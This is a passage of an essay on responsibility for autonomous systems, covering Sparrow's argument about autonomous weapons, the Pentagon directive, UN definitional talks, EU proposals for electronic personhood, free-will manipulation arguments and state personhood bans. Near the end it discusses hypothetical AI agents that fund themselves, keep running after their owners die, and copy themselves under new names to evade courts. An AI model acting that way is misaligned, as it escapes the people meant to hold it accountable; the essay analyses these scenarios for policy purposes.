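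The same premise also depends on the sense of autonomy. Sparrow says that many existing weapons are autonomous only in pursuing a target without immediate human control, and that these raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. Operational autonomy is therefore not enough for the argument. The argument concerns future weapons that would act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise them through experience. That is close to moral autonomy, and Sparrow holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously in this sense.

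The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow argues that an army treats enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because prosecutors cannot deter war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and condemns a weapon only if such accidents are typical of it.

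### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow first considers the people who designed and programmed the weapon. They are responsible if they were negligent, but he gives two reasons they might not have been. They may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

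The comparison with parents is weak because developers, unlike parents, specify what a weapon can do, test it and sell it to an army. A breeder who trains and sells guard dogs is a closer comparison. The breeder cannot predict every bite, but has to take care over which dogs to sell and what to tell the buyers.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and artillery provides a precedent. Shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who orders them fired accepts that risk. Sparrow agrees that this may be the right approach if a weapon's autonomy means only that its behaviour is somewhat unpredictable.

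He thinks the comparison fails for weapons that choose their own targets. If autonomy were just unpredictability, more autonomous weapons would be less reliable, yet armies expect smart weapons to hit the right targets more often. Autonomy must therefore also mean that the officer's orders influence what the weapon does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

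This is the weakest step in the argument. A weapon can be more accurate than artillery on average and still fail in ways that are harder to anticipate. Sparrow also admits that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". But an officer can know that a weapon is dangerous without being able to explain why it fails. Suppose tests show that it attacks surrendering troops in one engagement out of a hundred. An officer who knows this and sends it where troops are likely to surrender has knowingly risked their lives, whatever process inside the weapon causes the attacks.

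The last candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that could move other people to sympathy or remorse. An army could restrain or destroy a robot, but this would not punish a robot that could not suffer. A robot that could suffer would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending robots to war would no longer spare anyone. Making a machine legally liable is a separate proposal, since companies can be liable without suffering.

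Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not fully understand their moral significance. Their commanders do not control everything they do, and the children are not fit subjects for punishment. The law addresses part of this problem by making it a crime to put children into war at all. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting and using children under 15 as soldiers, and prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled each shot. A ban on weapons that nobody can adequately control would work similarly. But such a conviction does not make the commander guilty of each killing, and Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for the killings themselves as well.

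### Replies that find a responsible person

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, the officer chose whether to send the aircraft, despite not choosing to kill them.

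This reply deals with control better than with knowledge. If the developer had assured the officer that the aircraft recognised surrender, and the tests seemed to confirm this, the officer did not know an important fact. Investigators would then have to ask whether the developer or the testers had been careless. If neither had, the reply shows that the officer contributed to the deaths, but not that the officer deserves blame for them.

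Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) accepts that a car or a military robot can be a kind of agent. But he describes its agency as supervised and deferential, because people set its goals and can stop it or change how it operates. He therefore assigns responsibility to the humans in the partnership. This is close to the relational view. It fits a drone whose operator is watching and can recall it, but fits less well once the drone has lost its radio link. Even then, somebody decided beforehand whether the drone should return, wait or keep attacking.

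Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Because that person volunteered, the blame is harder to call unfair. The arrangement would also give a defence minister a strong reason to ask difficult questions before approving a weapon. But agreeing to take the blame is different from being guilty, and knowing who agreed to take it would not tell a relative why the soldiers died.

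*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a more basic objection, arguing that the case against these weapons rests on an incoherent presupposition. There is certainly a tension in presupposing that a weapon is enough of an agent to take the decision away from people, but not enough of one to take the blame. Child soldiers show that both can be true at once. However, a child has a mind of its own before any army recruits it, whereas a weapon gets its aims, at least initially, from the people who build and train it. Unpredictable behaviour alone would not show that the weapon had acquired aims of its own.

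### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process with several forms, so one may apply where another does not. After the bombing, for example, the officer could owe an explanation without deserving punishment, and the developer could have a duty to correct the fault. This describes well how people respond to accidents, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about war crimes, which requires a person who deserves punishment.

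Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that a responsibility gap would result from human choices about technology and who has which duties, rather than from the machines' complexity. An army can refuse a weapon that nobody can answer for. If it accepts one and gives nobody the duty to supervise it, people created the gap. This argument applies the design view to responsibility.

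Johnson's approach is a strong reply to Matthias, who thought that society could not do without learning machines. It conflicts much less with Sparrow, who also wants armies to refuse the weapons. But it allows an army to use them if the army first assigns the duties properly, and Sparrow would say that this only chooses which officer to treat unfairly.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) explains why assigning duties may not be enough. People who suffer a wrong often want to see someone punished. A robot is a poor target for punishment, and its makers and users may owe compensation without having done anything that deserves punishment. Danaher warns that this mismatch could lead people to find scapegoats or lose trust in the law. An officer who accepted responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon did would be an obvious scapegoat.

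Markus Kneer and Markus Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) tested how participants from the United States, Japan and Germany reacted to the bombing of the surrendering soldiers. Many were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This matches the earlier finding that people blame a robot more if they read that it is autonomous. It suggests that calling a weapon autonomous could shield the people who used it from blame, though it does not show that the weapon deserves blame.

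Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap in 2021. In the case of the bombing, they would be:

- a culpability gap, if no person deserves blame for the deaths
- a moral accountability gap, if the officer and the engineers cannot explain to others, or even to themselves, what happened and why
- a public accountability gap, if the defence ministry cannot give citizens an adequate account of its decisions
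- an active responsibility gap, if the people who build and use the weapon are not aware of their duty to prevent such harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

This partly answers Tigard. Responsibility does take several forms, but each can fail, and fixing one may not fix the others. A court could convict the officer even if nobody could explain to the relatives why the aircraft attacked. A thorough public inquiry with good records could also explain the attack fully without finding a culprit. Engineers can do most about the last gap in the list, because they can address it before anybody dies.

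### The Pentagon's directive

US policy leaves open whether a weapon really makes choices. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves for the operator is a human one, as Sari (2026) points out in a working paper that still cites the 2023 version.

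This definition is based on function. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes the steps of an attack as including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, setting priorities, timing the shot and guiding the munition. Militaries have automated many of these steps, and some munitions complete an attack by themselves once a person has fired them. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific groups of targets selected by an operator. The Defense Science Board had recommended the same year that the Pentagon think about functions instead of a vehicle's overall level of autonomy.

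The definition concerns what a weapon can do, but the directive's main requirement is that the department design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the types of target, and nobody has to approve every shot. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

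The directive also reduces the problem of machines that keep learning. It requires realistic tests of weapons, and the department must test a system again if machine learning changes how it operates. But tests cannot cover every situation, and a network can behave unexpectedly in battle even if its weights have not changed since the last test.

Sparrow doubted that human approval would last. Combat may become too fast for people to decide in time, and enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Once one country fields weapons that do not need approval, others have a strong incentive to do the same. He also described fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong label has made the final decision, but the important mistake was in the label. The word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive leaves room to accommodate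 faster combat, so the directive does not prevent the loss of human approval that Sparrow feared.

### The definition in the UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 of them have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts worked on a definition from 2024 to 2026 and changed its wording several times.

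| Version | What the system can do | How its parts fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Draft discussed in September 2025 | Select and engage a target | "integrated combination" |
| Draft of December 2025 | Identify, select and engage a target | "functionally integrated combination" |
| Final report, September 2026 | Identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life | "operating together" |

Adding "identify" to the definition was one of the most debated issues in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word could narrow the definition, because if people identify a set of possible targets and the weapon only picks one and attacks it, a government could argue that the weapon does not perform all three functions. By December, the version that the experts had provisionally accepted included the word (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

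The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technology that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair explained that the definition does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but did not adopt them.

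The UN experts therefore took the opposite approach to the EU's AI Act, which uses the phrase "designed to operate". They did so because a government could otherwise describe an armed drone as a surveillance aircraft, or claim that it had never intended to use the autonomous mode. Read literally, the definition covers a weapon that can attack by itself even when its users require an operator to approve each shot.

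A test of capability fits the property view, but the definition also depends on how components relate to one another. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that modern armies connect many sensors, computers and weapons in networks. One sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination forms the autonomous weapon. The definition's earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. Its replacement, "operating together", is looser and could include equipment that merely might contribute to an attack. The chair said that the change did not alter the meaning, but the article questions this.

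The definition also excludes some attacks on targets that people have chosen. The chair distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers have identified, from a category within which the system decides what to attack. If an officer picks out five tanks on a screen and orders a drone to destroy them, she has selected the targets, but if she orders it to destroy any tank in the valley, the drone selects them. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way.

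States can accept these words without agreeing to new law. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations, and added that references to human judgment and control do not require constant direct control over a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged governments in August to keep the definition in the draft as a foundation for the rules that follow it.

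When the convention's members decided on 21 November what to do with the experts' work, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This lets governments start drafting but does not commit them to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

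### Why the rules point to commanders and states

Diplomats have also responded to the responsibility gap. In March 2026, the draft under discussion stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. In September, Armenia welcomed that the latest draft kept human responsibility and a human chain of command, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Countries disagree about whether this requires new law. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient, while others want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability.

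Existing law assigns responsibility to commanders and states because the law of war places obligations on them. It requires the people planning an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Those judgments depend on the place and time of the attack, which a weapon's developer usually does not know. States choose which weapons to buy, and Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons would be lawful.

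The UN text also lost a paragraph that might have said more about developers. Austria regretted the deletion and noted that the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The paragraph was removed because of this dispute over legal force, so its removal doesn't show that governments think developers have no responsibility.

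Other laws also shift attention away from weapons developers. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Supreme Court limited military contractors' liability in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. This defense resembles Sparrow's first reason for excusing programmers, since a developer that discloses a weapon's limits leaves the buyer to decide whether to accept them.

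Placing most of the responsibility on the commander has a practical advantage, because the commander can cancel an attack, restrict it to an empty area or wait for a better view, while an engineer on another continent cannot. But the commander may know little about how the weapon was trained, and if the rules give developers few duties, they have less reason to share that information. A sensible rule would require developers to tell the buyer how the weapon behaved in tests, including how often it failed to recognise people who were surrendering.

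The rules answer part of Sparrow's argument. He already accepts that a commander can be held responsible for the risk of using today's weapons, as with artillery. He also anticipated the diplomats' reply about the more autonomous weapons of the future, writing that people try to close the responsibility gap by stipulating that everything is either a mere tool or a full moral agent. Stating that responsibility stays with humans amounts to stipulating that these weapons are mere tools. A court would then know whom to question, but the stipulation cannot make an officer guilty of something the officer could neither control nor foresee.

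Under criminal law, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this doctrine presupposes a subordinate who can commit a crime. If a weapon caused the harm, a prosecutor has to rely on what the commander decided and knew, and many war crimes require intent or knowledge. State responsibility is easier to establish. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. A state would find it hard to escape this responsibility by arguing that the weapon, not the crew who launched it, chose the target.

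The best reply to Sparrow is that a person can be responsible for the decision to launch. An officer who cannot tell whether a weapon will spare soldiers who surrender cannot judge whether the attack will be lawful, and should not order it. An officer who orders it anyway has done something wrong before the weapon selects anybody. But the weapon might bomb surrendering soldiers even though the developer was careful, the tests were thorough and the officer had good reason to trust it. The state could still owe the families compensation and an explanation, but there might be nobody who deserved to go to prison.

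## The proposal to make robots legal persons

Sparrow rejected the idea of blaming a weapon because nobody can punish it. Compensation, unlike punishment, does not require the ability to suffer, and courts regularly order companies to pay it. In February 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of one day making the most autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they cause.

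### From autonomy to electronic persons

The idea comes from the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. It had no binding force. Parliament's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A robot's autonomy is its ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Parliament called it "purely technological" and held that designers determine its degree when they decide how elaborately the robot will interact with its surroundings.
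2. The more autonomous robots are, the less they are "simple tools in the hands of other actors", such as the manufacturer, owner or user.
3. If a robot can take autonomous decisions, traditional rules will not identify who should pay for the damage.
4. Robots may therefore need a new legal category of their own.

The first step treats autonomy as a design choice and makes clear that Parliament did not mean moral autonomy. The second step does not follow from the first. If designers determine how autonomous a robot is, the designers of a very autonomous robot made ambitious choices, but they are no less connected to it than the designers of a simple robot are to theirs. A washing machine is still a tool, even though it needs far less attention than a washboard.

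Other parts of the resolution show that the third step is overstated. Parliament acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could already be strictly liable for what a robot did, and that product liability law applied to robots. Its better argument was that an injured person had to prove the product was defective, which could be hard if the robot had learned the harmful behaviour from its own experience. But lawmakers can solve that problem by changing what the victim has to prove.

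The European Parliament's approach to dividing liability fits much better with the view that autonomy is a design choice. It wrote that the greater a robot's autonomy and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It added that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage" and treated electronic personality as an option for the long run.

### Registration, insurance and a fund

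Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study, and electronic personality came last. The others concerned money and records. Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist. Under these options:

- The robot's producer or owner would have had to insure it, as car owners do. Car insurance covers human acts and failures, but Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.
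- A compensation fund would pay if no insurance covered the accident.
- Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or who jointly took out insurance, could receive limited liability in return.
- The robot would have a registration number in an EU register. The cyclist could use it to look up the robot's fund, the names of the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage.

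Parliament insisted that compensation for harm other than property damage should not be reduced merely because a "non-human agent" caused it. A cyclist injured by a robot could therefore claim in full for a broken leg, but perhaps not for a damaged bicycle.

None of this requires the robot to be a legal person. British law already makes insurers pay the victims of self-driving cars first and recover the money later, without making the car a legal person. Making the robot a person would give the cyclist another defendant, but the money would still come from the insurer or the fund. The annex to the resolution, which sets out what the European Parliament wanted in the new law, includes the register, the insurance and the fund, but not electronic personality.

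### The open letter and Parliament's reversal

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 asking it not to create the new status (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). By mid-April more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it. The signatories said an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*).

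The signatories argued that no existing kind of legal person would suit a robot. If the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, which could conflict with the rights of people. UP' Magazine quotes their argument that a robot treated like a company would need people to represent and direct it.

The argument about human rights is weak, because legislators can choose which rights to grant. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote or marry, and Parliament wanted electronic persons mainly so that they could pay damages. The comparison with companies is a stronger objection. A company acts through directors and employees, who can appear in court, sign a settlement or change a dangerous practice. A robot would need someone to do these things for it, and that person would already be an obvious one to hold liable.

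Mady Delvaux, the member of Parliament responsible for the report behind the resolution, replied that the resolution asked only for a study of the new status. Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human* reports that she personally preferred to hold whoever was best able to prevent the risk responsible.

Parliament reversed its position in an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI. It considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. This reasoning was more consistent with its 2017 definition, which had attributed a robot's autonomy to its design. Parliament recommended strict liability for those who operate high-risk systems, and kept its earlier proposal for compulsory insurance, which would cover this liability.

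### Legal personality and moral responsibility

Legal personality is often understood as a bundle of rights and obligations, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. A legal person can commonly own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal systems can grant this status to almost anything. Companies, some temples in India and a river in New Zealand all have it, each with a different set of rights and duties.

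Legal personality does not require moral autonomy. A company becomes a legal person when it is registered, before it has made any decisions. Some philosophers believe that companies can be moral agents, but registration does not depend on whether they are. Having moral autonomy also does not guarantee legal personality. People held in slavery had principles of their own and tried to live by them, but the law treated them as property.

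A court can order a company to pay damages without deciding whether the company deserves blame, and it could do the same to a robot if legislators allowed it. But legal personhood would not make a robot morally responsible for hurting people if it could not understand why it should not hurt them.

This also weakens the link Parliament drew in 2017 between autonomy and legal personality. Operational autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality. Rivers and temples have been recognized as legal persons with almost no autonomy, while a thermostat has some and is not a legal person. The decision to create a new legal person depends on whom it would help.

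### Persons who cannot pay

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue that electronic persons would mostly help those who wanted to avoid liability. They accept that legislators could create such persons, but worry that a legal person may have obligations that nobody can enforce in practice.

Suppose the firm that runs the delivery robot has it declared an electronic person and puts €10,000 in its account. Each month the firm withdraws whatever the robot earns. If the cyclist wins €500,000 in court, the robot is legally bound to pay, but the cyclist receives €10,000 at most. Courts can make a company's owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. Bryson and colleagues doubt that courts would find this any easier with a new kind of legal person.

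Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal personality. It ran up debts while trying to control the world tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors could not recover their money from the Council, so they tried to sue the member states, but England's highest court found no rule that made the states liable for the Council's debts.

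Bryson and colleagues also consider a robot that no person or company is responsible for. When people cannot afford to pay damages, the law has other ways to hold them to account, ranging from an apology to prison. None of these would mean much to a robot. It is also unclear who would speak for the robot in court.

Parliament's proposed insurance and fund partly answer this objection, since a well-insured robot can pay. But if the insurer pays the cyclist, the main remaining effect of the robot's personality is to protect the firm from claims above the insured amount. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity even without such legislation. For robots with a known owner or manufacturer, electronic personality therefore substantially benefits companies while offering victims very little.

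### Moral agents without responsibility

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a machine can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. They defined an agent as something that interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They considered it a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or free will.

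Whether something has these three features depends on what the observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. One example is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. An opponent who sees only its moves will find that it adapts, but someone who also knows the procedure for adding and removing beads will see that the procedure never changes. Their view makes autonomy depend on how the system is described, while the relational view makes it depend on the task, the setting and the people involved.

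Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, but it deserves no moral credit because the search is a game to it. Similarly, a program could be the source of a harm without deserving blame. People could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting the program, as engineers already do with faulty software.

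The distinction is useful to investigators, who can establish that the maintenance agent deleted a customer's records before anyone decides who was at fault. The terminology is less helpful, because Floridi and Sanders call such agents "accountable" but not "responsible", while most policy documents use "accountable" for a person or company that must explain itself or pay. In experiments, people partly excuse the humans involved when an autonomous weapon does something terrible. Describing software as an accountable moral agent could easily encourage that mistake.

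### If someone chose the agent's values

Floridi and Sanders set a low standard for moral agency. A future machine might meet a much higher one by examining its own aims, endorsing some, giving up others for good reasons, and acting on the result. It would then seem to have moral autonomy, except that a developer might have designed it to arrive at exactly those aims.

Philosophers have long used imaginary humans to discuss this puzzle. Their main interest is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Compatibilists believe people can act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Critics of compatibilism use stories about designed or manipulated people to argue that determinism would rule this out.

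Alfred Mele presents one such story in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would grow into a person who would bring it about. She assembles that zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman named Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up healthy and rational, with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides what is best and does it, as Diana planned.

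The zygote argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible, because of how Diana made his zygote.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie and anyone else who grows from a zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. If determinism is true, then, nobody acts freely or is morally responsible.

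Mele does not endorse the conclusion. He presents the argument as a serious challenge to compatibilism but remains neutral on whether compatibilism is true.

Derk Pereboom's version, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), uses four cases, each closer to ordinary life than the last. In every case, Professor Plum kills White for personal gain. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, which is Frankfurt's condition, and he would have acted differently given strong enough reasons. The cases differ only in the origin of his selfish reasoning.

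| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes, in a deterministic universe |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

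Some compatibilists reply that there is a relevant difference. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible only if they have made their way of deciding their own, partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame. The Plum of Case 1 may never have had the chance to do this. The reply does not help with Ernie, who grew up normally and could have gone through the whole process.

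Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but argues in the opposite direction, from Case 4 to Case 1. It is not obvious that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 lacks responsibility, so if nothing important changes between the cases, it is not obvious that the Plum of Case 1 lacks it either. This reply leaves open the possibility that someone under the moment-to-moment control of neuroscientists might deserve blame, which many people find hard to believe.

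The compatibilist view of Ernie is more convincing. Suppose that an ordinary couple had, by pure chance, conceived a zygote identical to Ernie's in the same circumstances. The child would have had the same thoughts and made the same decisions as Ernie. It is hard to see why he should be responsible if nobody planned his life but not if Diana did, since her plan is not evidence of how well he thinks.

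Diana's responsibility is a separate question from Ernie's. In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt distinguished being fully responsible from being solely responsible. If someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. In the same way, Ernie's acts could be his own without excusing Diana. If the critics of compatibilism are right, Ernie is not responsible, but that does not excuse Diana either.

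A developer who deliberately gave a machine harmful aims would be in Diana's position, even if the machine sincerely endorsed them. Most developers of language models usually lack her intention because they know far less than she does. They influence a model's tendencies through training but cannot predict exactly what it will do. Their responsibility then depends on the ordinary questions of what they could have foreseen and whether they took enough care. A court can judge either kind of developer without deciding whether the machine's values are its own. That question would matter if someone proposed to blame the machine, or to give it rights for its own sake.

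### Idaho and Utah rule it out

Two American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, bodies of water, weather and much else.

AI was a minor concern in the debates, which *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) examines. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, said the farming industry had alerted her to campaigns for animal personhood. When colleagues asked about problems in Idaho, she knew of none and called the bill "proactive". Her example about machines was a planned Texas brothel whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. In Utah, the sponsor Walt Brooks told the House that "a person is a person, and a tree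 is not". He worried mainly that environmentalists would use personhood as a legal weapon.

Neither statute mentions autonomy or compensation. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law article based partly on conversations with state representatives, concludes that legislators judged personhood by genetics. They had used that standard to recognise embryos as persons, and they applied it to AI.

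Companies do not fit this standard. Nichols's first draft covered "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included humans and corporations. A second version added the word "nonhuman" and protected the status of companies, cities and other existing legal entities. Senator Michelle Stennett objected that recognising corporations but no other nonhuman persons was inconsistent. The bill still passed the Idaho Senate by 30 votes to 5. Liebman, who directs an animal law programme, argues that the laws conflict with the leading theories of legal personhood. He is probably right, but legislators can treat a company and a robot differently if they have a practical reason, and Bryson and colleagues offer one that hardly came up in the debates.

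The exemption for companies also leaves a gap, because if an AI system can run a company, it can act through a legal person without becoming one. According to Liebman, the legal scholar Linda Halsey argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations", which operate through AI.

Other states have considered similar measures. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to both AI and corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and, unlike the Idaho and Utah laws, address liability. It would make the systems' owners or users responsible for harm, while leaving room for claims against developers. This rule is more useful to an injured person because it also establishes who can be sued.

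### Agents that outlive their owners

The Law Commission reopened the question in July 2025, though it made no proposals for reform. It was concerned about "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. In one example, a household robot injures a baby while cleaning. The manufacturer had tested the robot thoroughly without it hurting anyone, and nobody can find out why it injured the baby. Such harm was arguably foreseeable, since the robot moved around a home where a baby might be, but a negligence claim would still fail if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

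The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some losses uncompensated, so such a gap may be acceptable. If it is not, giving AI systems legal personality is one "potentially radical" way to fill it. The paper mentions three possible benefits:

- Someone harmed by an AI system would have a defendant.
- Developers might innovate more if they were separate from the system's liabilities.
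- AI systems might behave more safely to avoid being liable themselves.

The second benefit is hard to distinguish from the main danger the paper lists, which is that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields". The third depends on a developer building a system that adjusts its behaviour to avoid losing money. The paper also raises the question of how a court would judge whether an AI system had taken reasonable care, when the system may be better than a human professional at some things and worse at others. It expresses doubt that any system in 2025 was advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

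Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, make a stronger case for legal personality by focusing on agents without owners. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. There is no owner to sue, and the software may have come from so many contributors that nobody can identify a responsible developer.

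Their model is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a claimant can proceed against the vessel itself. If the owner does not appear and pay, the court can sell it. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating some AI agents similarly:

1. The agent registers before it can do business, and receives a title that identifies it.
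2. It holds capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. Roman law had a comparable arrangement in which an enslaved person traded with a separate fund, and the owner's liability was limited to that fund.
3. If the agent causes harm, a court can seize its money or withdraw its title.
4. Companies that provide the underlying AI models, and other agents, then refuse to deal with it.

Leibo and colleagues recognise a weakness in the comparison with ships. A ship is expensive and there is only one of it, so its owner has good reason to appear in court, but an agent could copy itself and return under a new name. They propose permanent identities, records of which agent created which, and checks by the few companies that provide the most powerful models. These measures would make evasion harder, but would work less well against agents running on models that anyone can download.

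Leibo and colleagues also consider the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible human or company. They reject it because owners die or hide. But someone who hides behind shell companies is unlikely to register an agent honestly either. If the owner of a registered agent dies, the law could require the heirs to take it over or shut it down, much as they would deal with a dog or a car. Legal personhood would be most useful for an agent that had been registered and funded, had then lost its owner, and was doing something too important to switch off. Even then, a court might be able to seize the agent's funds without making it a person.

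On this account, autonomy itself may be a quality that a community attributes to an AI system. Respecting that autonomy would mean acknowledging what the system's designers built it to do or what others permit it to do. Leibo and colleagues also treat personhood as something a community attributes, and they partly reject the distinction between legal and moral persons. But if communities decide who is a person, it is hard to explain what was wrong with laws that treated enslaved people as property. Leibo and colleagues describe dignity as a social tool that people came to value after seeing the cruelty its absence allowed. This explains why people adopted the idea, but the enslaved were surely wronged before anyone else recognised it.

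Three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed an approach that does not need new legal persons. They classify AI systems as medieval English law classified dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives examples of each type.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can clearly answer for it |
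|---|---|---|
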